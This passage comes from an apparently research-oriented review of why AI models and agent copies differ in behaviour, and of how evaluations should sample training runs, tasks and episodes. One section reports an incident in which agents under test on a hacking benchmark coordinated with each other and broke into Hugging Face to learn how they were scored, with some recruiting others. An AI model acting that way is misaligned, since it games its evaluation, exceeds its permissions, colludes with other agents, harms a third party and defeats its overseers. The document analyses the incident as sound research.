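Part of this gap is probably due to chance in generating the responses. A share of about 0.78 from 440 requests has a standard error of up to 0.02, so the highest and lowest of five identical models could differ by nearly 0.05. Fraser and colleagues also had 20 combinations of model, data and number of passes to choose from, and the largest of 20 such gaps could reach about 0.08 by chance. Scores did vary when they tested one fine-tuned model five times. Their tests at a sampling temperature of zero are better evidence that the seed has an effect, because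 they removed that source of variation and some differences between seeds remained.

Fraser and colleagues measured how often models fulfil unsafe requests, so their results are compatible with the twin study, in which the post-training seed changed the average rate more than it changed the profile. Seeds may also affect emergent misalignment, but the experiments described earlier used only two seeds per model.

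### Where cognitive biases come from

If refusal patterns come mainly from the pretraining run, other tendencies might too. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) examined cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from logical choice, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

In one study, researchers trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data, with three seeds for each combination. Each set had originally been used for one of the models. This design, which they call cross-tuning, separates the effect of the pretrained model from that of the instruction data. They then measured 32 biases by comparing a model's responses to a neutral question with its responses to a version designed to trigger the bias.

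Itzhak and colleagues found that models built on the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models that shared only instruction data. By the average distances they report, the bias profiles of models built on different pretrained models, of the two tested, were about 12% further apart than those of models built on the same one. The corresponding difference for instruction data was 4%. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

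A difference of 12% is modest support for the claim that pretraining is the main source of bias. Much of the variation was between models built on the same pretrained model. When Itzhak and colleagues averaged the biases over three seeds and compared them with those of the original fine-tuned models, the correlations were 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. These correlations, which they describe as strong, leave 76% and 65% of the variation unexplained. Some of that may come from differences in method, because fine-tuning the new models needed less compute and, for one data set, used far fewer examples.

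"Pretraining" also covers several possible causes here. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and training texts, and each was pretrained only once, so their different biases could come from either of those differences or from chance. The twin study could separate the effect of the data from that of the run, and it gives a reason not to assume that the training texts are responsible. It doesn't settle the question for biases, and the ranking of causes can differ between tasks. Chang and colleagues cite work on BERT, an earlier kind of language model, in which a new pretraining seed changed the answers to a task less than a new fine-tuning seed did.

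### How runs diverge and converge during training

The comparisons so far use finished models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed separate pretraining runs from the first step. They used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with five seeds for each size. At many checkpoints they compared the probabilities that two runs gave to the next token, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

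divergence = Σ *p* ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the two runs give to one token, and the sum covers all tokens. The divergence is 0 when the two runs give identical probabilities. If one run gives two possible tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.23.

The runs went through four phases:

| Training steps | What the models do | Difference between runs |
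|---|---|---|
| Up to 16 | Give all tokens similar probabilities | Steady |
| 16 to 256 | Learn how common each token is | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Begin to use context | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | Use context better | Slowly falls, faster in larger models |

The models improved at prediction throughout training, including in the third phase. So two runs can both get closer to the real patterns of language while becoming less like each other, because each learns to use context differently. Runs of the smallest models never reconverged and ended training about as different from each other as they started.

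The cloned fish grew steadily more different from one another, whereas the larger models diverged and then partly converged again. One plausible reason is that every run of a recipe is trained to predict the same text, while nothing comparable pushes two fish towards the same swimming speed.

The runs came to agree on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but on rare words they ended further apart than they began. An average over all tokens can therefore make runs look nearly converged when they still differ where the text leaves more room for choice, and a disposition may depend on those places.

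Fehlauer and colleagues measured word prediction, which is quite different from risk-taking or refusal, but their results raise the possibility that pretraining runs of very large models behave more alike. In the twin study, the advantage of sharing a run was 0.204 for models with 150 million weights, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for 1 billion. The drop at the largest size fits that possibility, but three runs at each of three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

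### What post-training adds

Models' self-reported personality traits become much steadier after post-training. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han and colleagues gave Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires to six pretrained models and to the instruction-following version of each. They asked every question 27 times, under three system prompts and three temperatures.

After post-training, scores varied significantly less on five of the six traits, all except agreeableness. Han and colleagues give the reduction as 40% to 45% in one place and 60% to 66% in another. The traits also became more closely related. Before post-training, self-regulation was related only to conscientiousness and agreeableness, but afterwards it was related to all five personality traits.

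Post-training shifted the answers in a common direction as well. When a set of answers was one standard deviation higher in openness, the odds that it came from a post-trained model were 4.4 times as high. The factor was 2.1 for agreeableness and 0.30 for neuroticism, so neurotic answers were more typical of pretrained models. These factors are calculated from the published regression coefficients, which Han and colleagues interpret as differences between the two groups in standard deviations. This kind of regression doesn't estimate those differences.

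Steadier self-ratings after post-training do not show that post-training creates individuality. A pretrained model has learned to continue text, not to answer questions about itself, so its ratings may be close to arbitrary. Post-training may make them steadier only because it teaches the model to answer questionnaires. If it also makes every model agreeable and calm, it may reduce the differences between models as much as the variation within each one, and repeatability would then be no higher.

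This helps explain how post-training and the pretraining run can both matter. Post-training can teach every model to refuse harmful requests, while small differences left over from pretraining determine which requests a particular model fails to refuse. Chang and colleagues cite a study with a similar result, in which the models were branches of one pretraining run and differed only in the last 1% of their training text. Their refusals were alike after the first stage of post-training but differed by the end, although every model had the same post-training. A difference between two checkpoints may therefore be present in the weights before any test can reveal it.

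### From one release to the next

Developers also replace their models every few months, often under much the same name. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* compared its six factors from agent logs with the models' release dates:

| Factor | Correlation with release date |
|---|---|
| Planful | 0.42 |
| Absolutist | −0.06 |
| Deliberate | −0.24 |
| Talkative | −0.36 |
| Energetic | −0.53 |
| Responsible | −0.68 |

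Newer models state their plans more often and use less of the polite, collaborative language that defines the "responsible" factor. Release date alone accounts for 46% of the variation in that factor. The researchers suggest this is because developers now train models for agent work, which rewards terse, planned execution over conversation. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

The correlations compare 80 different models and don't follow any one of them over time, so they could partly reflect changes in which developers have models in the logs. Some changes also appear within a single product line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the two most "responsible" models by a wide margin, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the least. Claude models from versions 4.0 to 4.5 were among the most energetic, while Claude Opus 4.8 was among the least. Other lines depart from the general trend. Nearly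 all of OpenAI's models scored below average on planning, and GPT-5.1 scored lowest, although it is far from the oldest model in the set.

More planful models also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.38. The researchers conclude that planning directly helps models succeed, but newer models are both more planful and more capable, so the correlation might exist even if stating plans didn't help.

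A new release can come from a new pretraining run with a new training recipe, or from further training of an older model, and developers seldom say which. A product name is therefore a poor way to define an individual, and a disposition measured in one version needs to be measured again in the next.

The zebra finch results suggest that links between dispositions need retesting too. In Wuerz and Krüger's study, fearlessness and, more modestly, exploration (a repeatability of 0.28 over all six rounds) lasted longer than the links between traits. For example, the correlation between activity and aggression was 0.49 in young adults (interval 0.23 to 0.68) but −0.20 by maturity (−0.46 to 0.10). The intervals don't overlap, so the later result isn't just a failure to detect the same link again, although temporary influences in one test round may have produced part of the original correlation.

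After another round of post-training, a group of AI models could similarly keep the same ranking on risk-taking, but that ranking might no longer predict how well they follow rules. A test of risk-taking would then no longer show which models needed closer checks.

### Large models are rarely trained twice

The twin study stops at 1 billion weights because it needed several full pretraining runs of the same recipe, and DataDecide provides them only up to that size. Repeating pretraining at larger sizes is expensive. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models of 7 billion weights, differing only in their starting weights. Each took about 15,000 hours on an A100 chip, so all ten would occupy 100 such chips for about two months. The leading commercial models are far more expensive to pretrain, which helps to explain why developers rarely pretrain one twice.

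The twin study's percentages don't apply directly to those commercial models. Their developers use different architectures, data and safety training, so their recipes probably differ much more than the 25 in DataDecide. That would make the recipe's share of the variation larger and the run's share smaller, even if chance changed each model as much as it does the small models.

The study also measured responses to single requests, not the actions of agents with tools. It therefore doesn't show whether models from two pretraining runs of the same recipe would differ as much in how they gamble with a budget or treat a partner. Researchers could find out by giving a set of runs like the ten 7-billion-parameter models the same post-training, then testing them all on the same games and tasks.

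## Differences between copies of the same model

Separate training runs of the same recipe produce different weights, so the resulting models differ in ways that persist across tests. Copies of a single trained model have identical weights, so any lasting differences between them must come from outside the weights.

### Fresh copies are interchangeable

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model with the same prompt, settings and tools, and no copy keeps a memory between runs. The probability of each next token depends on the weights, the text so far and the settings, not on which copy is running, so every run of every copy is a draw from the same distribution. The variance among copies (V_among) is therefore zero, and so is the true repeatability across fresh runs, however much behaviour varies from run to run.

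Interchangeable copies can have very different records by chance. If 1,000 copies each complete ten runs, with a 30% chance of breaking a rule on each run, about 28 will never break it and one or two will break it at least eight times. Someone reading the logs might conclude that some copies are careful and others reckless, but each copy would be expected to break the rule three times in its next ten runs.

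Setting the sampling temperature to zero doesn't reliably remove this variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of one coding agent on the same task at that setting. The runs shared their first 93 tokens, then diverged into different strategies, and only one succeeded. If generation were perfectly repeatable, both variances would be zero and R would be undefined.

Copies can differ repeatably only if something that lasts distinguishes them:

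| What lasts | Example | How to test or remove its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Notes that an agent wrote in earlier sessions | Erase the notes or exchange them |
| Persona file | A description of one agent as cautious | Give every copy the same file |
| Role | One copy assigns work and the others do it | Rotate the roles |
| Position | One copy starts near many others | Rotate the starting positions |
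| Serving software | One copy always runs on a server that stores the weights less precisely | Assign servers at random |

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) simulated a society of fifty agents. They fixed the exact version of the weights and the serving software before they began, and avoided commercial services for their main experiment because providers can update a model without notice. They also distributed requests randomly among four server groups, so any difference between servers would have added noise to every agent's behaviour instead of making some agents consistently different from the others.

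### How much one agent varies between runs

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured run-to-run variation in six models. Each model attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding a free calendar slot, ten times each at a sampling temperature of 1. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model.

One score compared the order in which two runs used their tools. It counts the additions, removals and replacements needed to turn one run's list of tools into the other's, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. If one run looks up a contact, checks the calendar and sends an email, and another skips the calendar, their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

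The second score compares the arguments in two tool calls, which are the details an agent gives to a tool, such as a date or a search term. It divides the number of arguments the calls share by the number of distinct arguments across both. Two calls with three arguments each, two of them the same, score 2/4, or 0.5.

Tool sequences had an average similarity of 0.87 (95% interval 0.84 to 0.90), and arguments had an average of 0.69 (0.64 to 0.74). The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. For vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the two averages were lower, at 0.79 and 0.52. Llama 3.3 70B was the least consistent model in its choice of tools, averaging 3.3 different sequences in ten runs, compared with 1.6 to 2.2 for the others.

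These figures show how much two runs can differ even without any individual difference between copies. A single copy repeating a task will often choose different search terms, just as two copies might.

Yagubyan calls the variation in tool arguments benign because it did not predict whether the agent completed the task correctly. The variation may matter more for rule-following, because deleting a temporary file and deleting a protected one can use the same tools in the same order and differ only in the file name.

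### How one run can imitate individuality

If a model happens to write "speed matters most" at the start of a task, that sentence stays in the context and can influence every later decision. The agent may then behave consistently for the rest of the run, but another run of the same model could begin with a different sentence that leads to different behaviour.

Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions in each run, each between a safe option and a risky one. By chance, half of its runs begin with a bold plan, after which it takes the risky option 60% of the time. The other half begin with a cautious plan, after which it takes the risky option 20% of the time. The right statistical model has separate terms for the copy and the run:

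score = overall mean + copy + run + residual

The variance between runs is 0.04, the residual variance is 0.20 and the variance between copies is zero. These are the correlations a researcher would expect to find:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two single decisions in the same run | 0.17 |
| Averages of the odd and even decisions in the same run | 0.67 |
| Averages of two fresh runs of the same copy | 0 |

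A researcher who ran each copy only once would see the first two correlations and could mistake them for individuality. They couldn't detect the mistake from that data, because one run per copy gives no way to separate the effect of the copy from the effect of the run. A second fresh run of each copy would show that the first run's behaviour doesn't predict the second's.

The tendency is still real while the run lasts. In a month-long session, a bold plan from the first day could affect decisions throughout the month. But the tendency belongs to that session and disappears when the session ends without leaving any memory.

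In studies of real agents, runs often diverge early, which supports the first step of this mechanism. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that coding agents typically diverged within the first few tokens they produced. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) examined a company's document-search assistant, which answered each of 739 questions ten times. Most divergence began when the assistant planned its search, before it had retrieved any documents.

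Yagubyan likewise found that 60% of first divergences came in the first two steps. That figure is less striking given that even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls, so two steps made up most of a typical run. Early divergence also doesn't prove that the first choice shaped the later ones. A researcher could test that by inserting the bold or the cautious opening into otherwise identical runs and comparing what follows.

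### Twenty-two copies on a ring road

In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) tested whether copies keep their tendencies across runs. They simulated 22 cars on a circular road 230 metres long, each controlled by a copy of GLM-4-Flash. Every half-second, each copy received its speed, the gap to the car in front, the difference between the two cars' speeds and a five-second history. It then chose whether to speed up, slow down or continue as before. Separate software prevented collisions.

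The cars soon produced stop-and-go waves like those human drivers create. Copies in similar situations also made opposite choices. Ten seconds into one run, three cars were travelling at 8.3 metres per second with gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 metres. Two reduced their target speed by 0.1 metres per second and the third raised its target by 0.5. In that run, 18% of decision rounds contained at least one pair of cars that faced similar gaps and relative speeds but adjusted in opposite directions.

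Qi and Guan tested whether some copies were habitually faster drivers, using five runs in which every car started at the same speed. They recorded whether each car's average adjustment was positive or negative in each run. None of the 22 cars kept the same sign in all five runs. Qi and Guan conclude that differences between cars arise within a run and are not a stable feature of the copy.

The result fits interchangeability, but chance would often produce it even if some tendencies were stable. If each sign is like a coin toss, a car has a 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 chance of getting the same sign all five times. Among 22 cars, the expected number with the same sign every time is 22/16, or about 1.4, and the probability that there are none is (15/16)²², or 24%.

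If every car had a real leaning that gave its average the expected sign in 60% of runs, the probability of finding no consistent car would still be 13%. At 70%, it would fall below 2%, so the result is evidence against every car having a strong tendency, but it can't exclude mild ones. These calculations assume that the cars' results are independent, although each car reacts to the one in front.

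Qi and Guan also used only the first 2 to 22 seconds of each run, enough for about 4 to 44 decisions per car. In the shortest run, the cars' averages had a standard deviation of only 0.004 metres per second, so most cars had probably made no adjustment. A car that makes no adjustment has an average of zero, which has no sign, so five matching signs are even less likely.

Signs are also a poor measure of individual differences. If one car always accelerates more than the others, but traffic makes the whole fleet speed up in one run and slow down in the next, that car's sign could change even though its rank doesn't. A better test would be to subtract the fleet's average in each run and correlate the results across runs. With 22 cars, a correlation between two runs would need to exceed about 0.42 to be statistically significant, so averaging over more and longer runs would help.

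Qi and Guan also report that the cars' average target speeds over a full 300-second run differed very little, with a standard deviation of 0.04 metres per second. This isn't good evidence of interchangeability either, because cars that can't overtake on a circular road must all travel at nearly the same average speed.

### Identical agents that acquire different memories

Memory lets a copy carry information from one run to the next. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten copies of a small Llama 2 model at random positions on a grid. The copies started without personas or memories, differing only in name and position. At each of 100 steps, they exchanged messages with nearby agents, rewrote a summary of their situation and chose where to move.

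Takata and colleagues gave every agent a Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 personality types, before the first step and after the last. Nine agents began with the same type and the tenth with another. By the end, the group had five types, and four agents shared the most common one. All ten had changed type, so the experience changed the agents in some shared ways as well as making them more different from each other.

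The experiment shows that different memories can lead to different answers, but not that the agents became stable individuals. Each agent took the questionnaire only once after the simulation, and the summary in its memory described its latest situation, so a few more steps might have changed both the summary and the answers. Several of the original scores were also close to the boundary between types, where a few different answers are enough to change the label. Testing each agent repeatedly at several late steps would show whether the differences lasted.

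Feedback could explain how small differences become lasting ones. Liu (2026), in *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, simulated this process without a language model. Initially identical agents settled into distinct, stable patterns when they could revise their own tendencies after acting, but a control group that couldn't revise them did not. This shows that feedback can work this way in principle, but not that ordinary memory files have the same effect.

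### Exchanging memories and personas

Alisch and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they reran a whole society of agents and then exchanged parts of those agents. The fifty agents all ran on one model, Qwen3.5-122B, but each had its own fixed persona and wrote its own memory. They had no assigned goal and could post publicly, send private messages or join group discussions. Each of the ten runs began from the same starting point, with empty memories.

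In every world, the agents began by contacting many others and ended with a few regular partners. The number of pairs that formed in at least four worlds was 1.9 times what chance would produce, after allowing for how sociable each agent was. The agents started each world with no memory of earlier ones, so the recurring preferences probably came from their personas. The finding may not generalise, because the same personas produced no excess of recurring pairs in ten worlds run on Llama 4 Scout.

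For the exchange experiments, Alisch and colleagues added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to another world. At saved checkpoints, they combined this agent's persona with an ordinary agent's memory, and an ordinary agent's persona with the authoritarian agent's memory. They then gave these combinations a set of personality tests with 105 measures.

With twenty different ordinary agents, exchanging either the memory or the persona moved the result about 60% of the way from ordinary to authoritarian, and the memory had a slightly larger effect. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because they measure distance from the centre of the ordinary agents, and changes in different directions don't simply add.

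Persona and memory are not independent causes here, because the authoritarian persona shaped what the agent wrote in its memory. All twenty comparisons also use that same extreme agent as the donor. Exchanges between two ordinary agents might show much smaller effects, or a different relative influence of persona and memory.

Alisch and colleagues also restarted the world after an exchange and watched what the agents did over the next 24 hours:

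| Persona | Source of memory and conversation | Actions | Items read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian agent | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian agent | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary agent | 49 | 52 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary agent | 4 | 9 |

The authoritarian agent had stopped acting before the exchange, and the ordinary agent that received its memory and conversation stopped too. The reverse exchange restored only a little activity. Alisch and colleagues conclude that behaviour follows the memory and conversation and that the persona doesn't redirect it. The gap between 49 actions and 4 suggests that the persona still mattered, but each combination was run only once, so the gap could also be due to chance.

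This second experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because the exchange also included the conversation history. A long record of turns in which an agent did nothing may encourage it to do nothing again, and the same effect can make behaviour within a single run look like an individual disposition. Exchanging only the memory files and starting a new conversation would separate the effect of memory from that of the conversation history.

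Memory, conversation and persona may also affect different behaviours to different degrees. In a wider set of six exchanges, agents that received another agent's memory and conversation moved 93% of the way towards that agent's preference for private or public messages. Agents that received only the other agent's persona moved 13% of the way on that measure but about half of the way on overall activity. Only two of the six exchanges involved personas, so the contrast is tentative.

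Persona files also had a large effect outside simulation. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* followed thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with about 400 sessions per agent. The agents varied in their persona files, models, and files of operating rules and memory settings. The persona file influenced behaviour most, especially the length of replies, while the model and the operating rules had more moderate effects on style and range of topics.

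Because the sessions were repeated over a week, these differences are unlikely to come from a chance choice in one session. But the experiment divided thirteen agents among three kinds of variation, so probably few agents shared the same configuration. Without such duplicates, researchers can't tell how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its files and how much from what happened to it during the week. Reply length is also very different from dispositions such as risk-taking or rule-following.

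### Who joined the Hugging Face attack

A serious incident in July 2026 raised the question of individual differences on a much larger scale. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, when many of them found a way to communicate through a shared software store. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the benchmark scored their work. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

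If all 1,200 agents were alike, each with a 58% chance of joining the attack, about 700 would join and 500 would not. So, as with the ten agents that each attempted a task once, the split does not show that some agents were willing to attack and others were not.

Differences in opportunity also explain much of the split. METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined. By subtraction, at most about a third of the remaining agents joined. Some agents' runs may have ended before the attack started, while others arrived later. But exposure was not random, and agents that stayed on the board for hours may already have been more inclined to cooperate with it because of something earlier in their runs.

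The agents also differed in ways that could be mistaken for individual dispositions. About 95% were instances of an unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They had different tasks, many of them impossible, and different budgets, and they had read different messages. Some believed they had already ruined their chance of passing, and other agents used that belief to persuade them to take part in experiments that might end their runs.

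One pair of agents shows why role and position matter. The agent that started the message board and one that arrived about ten hours later had the same task, but the later agent had a much larger remaining budget and received a file of the first agent's findings. The later agent became a coordinator and, while active, issued roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board. The larger budget and the file could explain this without any special disposition to lead.

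A few agents could have joined the activity but didn't. One judged it malicious and decided to avoid it. This single refusal doesn't show that the same copy would refuse again after a fresh start, or that another copy with the same history would refuse.

Three kinds of data would help to answer the question:

- **Matched records:** Researchers could compare agents with the same model, task, budget, arrival time and messages read. If joiners and non-joiners still differed in their earlier behaviour, something in their histories might explain the decision.
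- **Reruns from the moment of decision:** Researchers could restore each agent's saved state in an isolated simulation and run it twenty times with the same messages. If former joiners joined nearly every time and former non-joiners hardly ever did, their histories had already made them different.
- **Fresh starts:** Researchers could restart both groups with the same task and no history. If they joined at the same rate, the difference came from their runs and not from anything lasting about the copies.

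METR could not do the reruns because it had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. It had about 1,300 transcripts, which could support some matched comparisons. However, METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and warns that these AI analysts made mistakes, so people would need to check how they classified the decision of each agent being studied.

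### Experiments that separate the causes

To test for individual differences between copies, researchers need to measure each copy repeatedly and then change one possible cause at a time.

1. **Repeat the measurement.** Test every agent in several separate sessions, with tasks in different orders. An agent with memory may remember a test, so it is better to test a duplicate of its saved state, as Alisch and colleagues did, and leave the original undisturbed.
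2. **Reset the conversation.** Start a new session but keep the memory and persona files. A difference that disappears came from the earlier conversation. If it remains, erase the memory as well.
3. **Exchange the memories.** Give each agent another's notes while keeping its persona, role and server the same. If the behaviour moves with the notes, they are its source. A control group should have its own notes removed and restored, in case the procedure itself changes behaviour.
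4. **Exchange the roles.** Let the coordinator do assigned work and a worker coordinate. If whoever coordinates takes more risks, the tendency belongs to the role. If the former coordinator still takes more risks as a worker, its memory or persona is a more likely cause.

A crossed design, which tests every persona with every memory, would show how much each contributes to behaviour. Ten personas and ten memories would make 100 combinations, each of which needs several fresh runs. The memories should include some that the same persona wrote in different worlds. Otherwise, an apparent effect of memory might come from the persona that wrote it.

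The experiment also needs a control group of copies with no memory and identical prompts, roles and settings. With 20 copies and ten fresh runs of each, an estimated repeatability of zero would have a 95% interval extending only to about 0.1, if the scores are roughly normally distributed. A repeatability clearly above zero would suggest that the copies differed in some way, perhaps because each ran on its own server or had its own name in its prompt.

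## What stable differences mean for sampling in evaluations

Fresh copies of one model are interchangeable, so an evaluator gains nothing by spreading runs over many of them. Separately trained checkpoints can differ, and how many an evaluation needs depends on what the evaluator wants to make a claim about (the target of inference).

A company about to deploy a released model needs to know how that checkpoint behaves, so it should spend all its runs on that one. A researcher who claims that a training method makes agents more cautious is making a claim about every model the method could produce. If the researcher tests only one checkpoint, however thoroughly, the sample contains only one of those models.

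Published documentation rarely supports claims about methods. Choi, Kang and Ahn surveyed the model cards of 300 fine-tuned language models on Hugging Face in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026). Many cards listed the training settings in detail, often including the seed, but only three gave results from more than one training run, and none reported how often training failed.

### Two sources of error

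To keep test runs apart from training runs, call each test run an episode. Suppose a researcher trains *S* checkpoints with one recipe, divides *N* episodes equally among them and averages the scores. The standard error is the typical distance between this average and the average of all the models the recipe could produce:

standard error = √(V_train / *S* + V_episode / *N*)

V_train is the variance among the checkpoints' underlying average scores, and V_episode is the variance among episodes of one checkpoint. Suppose the score is the percentage of a budget that an agent stakes. If the standard deviation is 3 points among checkpoints and 20 points among episodes, V_train is 9 and V_episode is 400.

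| Checkpoints | Episodes in all | Error for the tested checkpoints | Error for the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

With one checkpoint, running a hundred times as many episodes reduces the error for the recipe only from 3.6 points to 3.0, and no number of episodes can bring it below 3. Five checkpoints with 20 episodes each give a smaller error than one checkpoint with 10,000 episodes.

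Comparing two recipes is even harder, because both averages contain error. With one checkpoint from each and unlimited episodes, two recipes that truly differ by 3 points would be ranked in the wrong order 24% of the time. In the twin study of refusal, comparisons based on single models gave the wrong order about as often. Chang and colleagues found that testing three separately pretrained models instead of one cut the error in a recipe's average from 3.44 points to 1.99.

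V_train varies widely between methods. Three training seeds of one method in *Projected Distillation* (2026) scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a set of mathematics problems. By contrast, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that three nearly identical reinforcement-learning runs differed by only about 2 points. It attributes most of the variation on individual benchmarks to the evaluation, so more training runs would have helped much less there.

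Those scores measure ability. V_train may be different for a disposition, and it can differ even between two related dispositions. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two post-training seeds at matching points in training. The seeds' rates of unsafe responses to harmful requests never differed by more than 2.3 percentage points, but their rates of needless refusals on one test differed by up to 8.0 points.

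If the researcher has to pay for the training runs, a standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of episodes per checkpoint:

episodes per checkpoint = √((V_episode / V_train) × (cost of a checkpoint / cost of an episode))

In the example, if training a checkpoint costs as much as 10,000 episodes, the best number of episodes per checkpoint is about 670. Beyond that, the money is better spent on another training run. If the checkpoints already exist, as in public model collections, adding one costs almost nothing, and the best design spreads the episodes over as many checkpoints as possible.

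### How 10,000 episodes can be worth 45

Episodes of one checkpoint form a cluster, because they share whatever is peculiar to that checkpoint. The effective sample size is the number of unrelated episodes, each from a different checkpoint, that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *m* is the number of episodes in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between two episodes in the same cluster, which is the repeatability of a single episode. In the example, *ρ* is 9 / 409, or 0.022. Even with this small correlation, 10,000 episodes of one checkpoint are equivalent to only 45 independent ones, while five checkpoints with 20 episodes each are equivalent to 71.

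Runs of the same task also form a cluster. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), coding agents attempted 136 tasks four times each under every condition, for 544 runs per condition. The researchers calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing whole tasks at random, keeping each task's runs together. If any two runs of the same task correlated at 0.5, the 544 runs would provide about as much evidence of average success on tasks of that kind as 218 independent runs. Treating all 544 as independent would then make the interval too narrow.

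### Adding tasks and harnesses

A claim may also extend to tasks and harnesses that the evaluator didn't use. If every checkpoint does the same *T* tasks in the same *H* harnesses, the formula gains two terms:

standard error = √(V_train / *S* + V_task / *T* + V_harness / *H* + V_episode / *N*)

A fuller version also includes interactions. For example, some training runs may produce models that are unusually bold on particular tasks. The variance from this interaction shrinks with the number of run-task combinations, *S* × *T*.

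Suppose V_task is 100 and V_harness is 25, and ignore the interactions. The table compares three ways to allocate 1,000 episodes for a single checkpoint. Each column gives the standard errors, in percentage points, for a broader claim than the column before it.

| Design | Only these tasks and harnesses | Similar tasks | Similar tasks and harnesses | Other checkpoints of the recipe as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
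| 10 tasks, 1 harness, 100 repeats | 0.6 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| 500 tasks, 1 harness, 2 repeats | 0.6 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| 125 tasks, 4 harnesses, 2 repeats | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

The designs are equally precise for the exact conditions tested, so error bars based only on repeats won't show how they differ. The second design is best for a company that will use one harness, and the third is best for a claim about the checkpoint in general.

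*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) estimated these variances in a real experiment. It trained small neural networks to find a ball on grid maps and compared designs with and without memory, using 30 training seeds for each design and 64 test maps. For the networks without memory, the choice of maps alone would give any claim about success on new maps a margin of error of about 7 points, no matter how many seeds the experiment used.

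How much repeated testing helped also depended on the score. Detecting a 10-point gap in success rates took 11 seeds per design, and testing every network three times instead of once reduced that only to 9. Detecting the same gap with a yes/no verdict on whether a network had learned the task took 93 seeds, but testing three times reduced that to 46, because most of the variation in the verdict was noise from testing. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved checkpoints of the 30 networks with memory, the verdict changed for eight of them.

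Repeats also add little when the questions account for most of the variation. In a test of language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributed 80% of the variance to the questions. For a fixed number of calls, it was therefore best to add new questions first, then new prompt wordings once the questions ran out. This roughly halved the error.

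Knopov and Shvai (2026) point out in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that a training method may happen to suit a particular benchmark. More training runs don't reduce this effect, and it doesn't show in the spread of the results. Evaluators can detect it only by using several benchmarks, however large each one is.

### How many runs an agent needs

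The most common practical question is how many times to repeat a test of one agent. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach et al., 2026) studied this with four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. Each task came with a published specialist model that the agent could find and operate. The researchers varied how much information the agent received, how it reasoned, how firmly the prompt told it to check its answer, how much time it had, and which of three Qwen3.5 models it used. Each of the resulting 432 configurations attempted every task five times.

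In 42% of cases, a configuration finished a task within the time limit on some attempts but not on others. The scores of finished runs also varied a great deal. The reliabilities below are for the three tasks on which the specialist model outperformed the agent's own model:

| Runs included | Reliability of one run | Reliability of five runs | Runs needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All finished runs | 0.39 | 0.76 | 6.2 |
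| Genuine attempts only | 0.46 | 0.81 | 4.7 |

A genuine attempt is a run that scored clearly better than a trivial answer. Wiedmann and colleagues recommend about five runs, which is consistent with the second row. The first row is the safer guide, though, because an evaluator can't know in advance which runs will be genuine attempts. The first row also excludes runs that hit the time limit. About 76% of runs on these three tasks finished, so an evaluator would need to start about eight to get 6.2 scores.

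The individuals in this study are configurations, and some of them differed greatly. For example, some agents had a full recipe for the task, while others had to work everything out. Telling similar agents apart takes far more runs. On the galaxy task, the average scores for the best and worst levels of information were 1.45 standard deviations of run-to-run noise apart, while those for the best and worst models were only 0.17 apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting the larger gap between two otherwise identical configurations, you need about 8 runs of each, compared with about 540 for the smaller gap.

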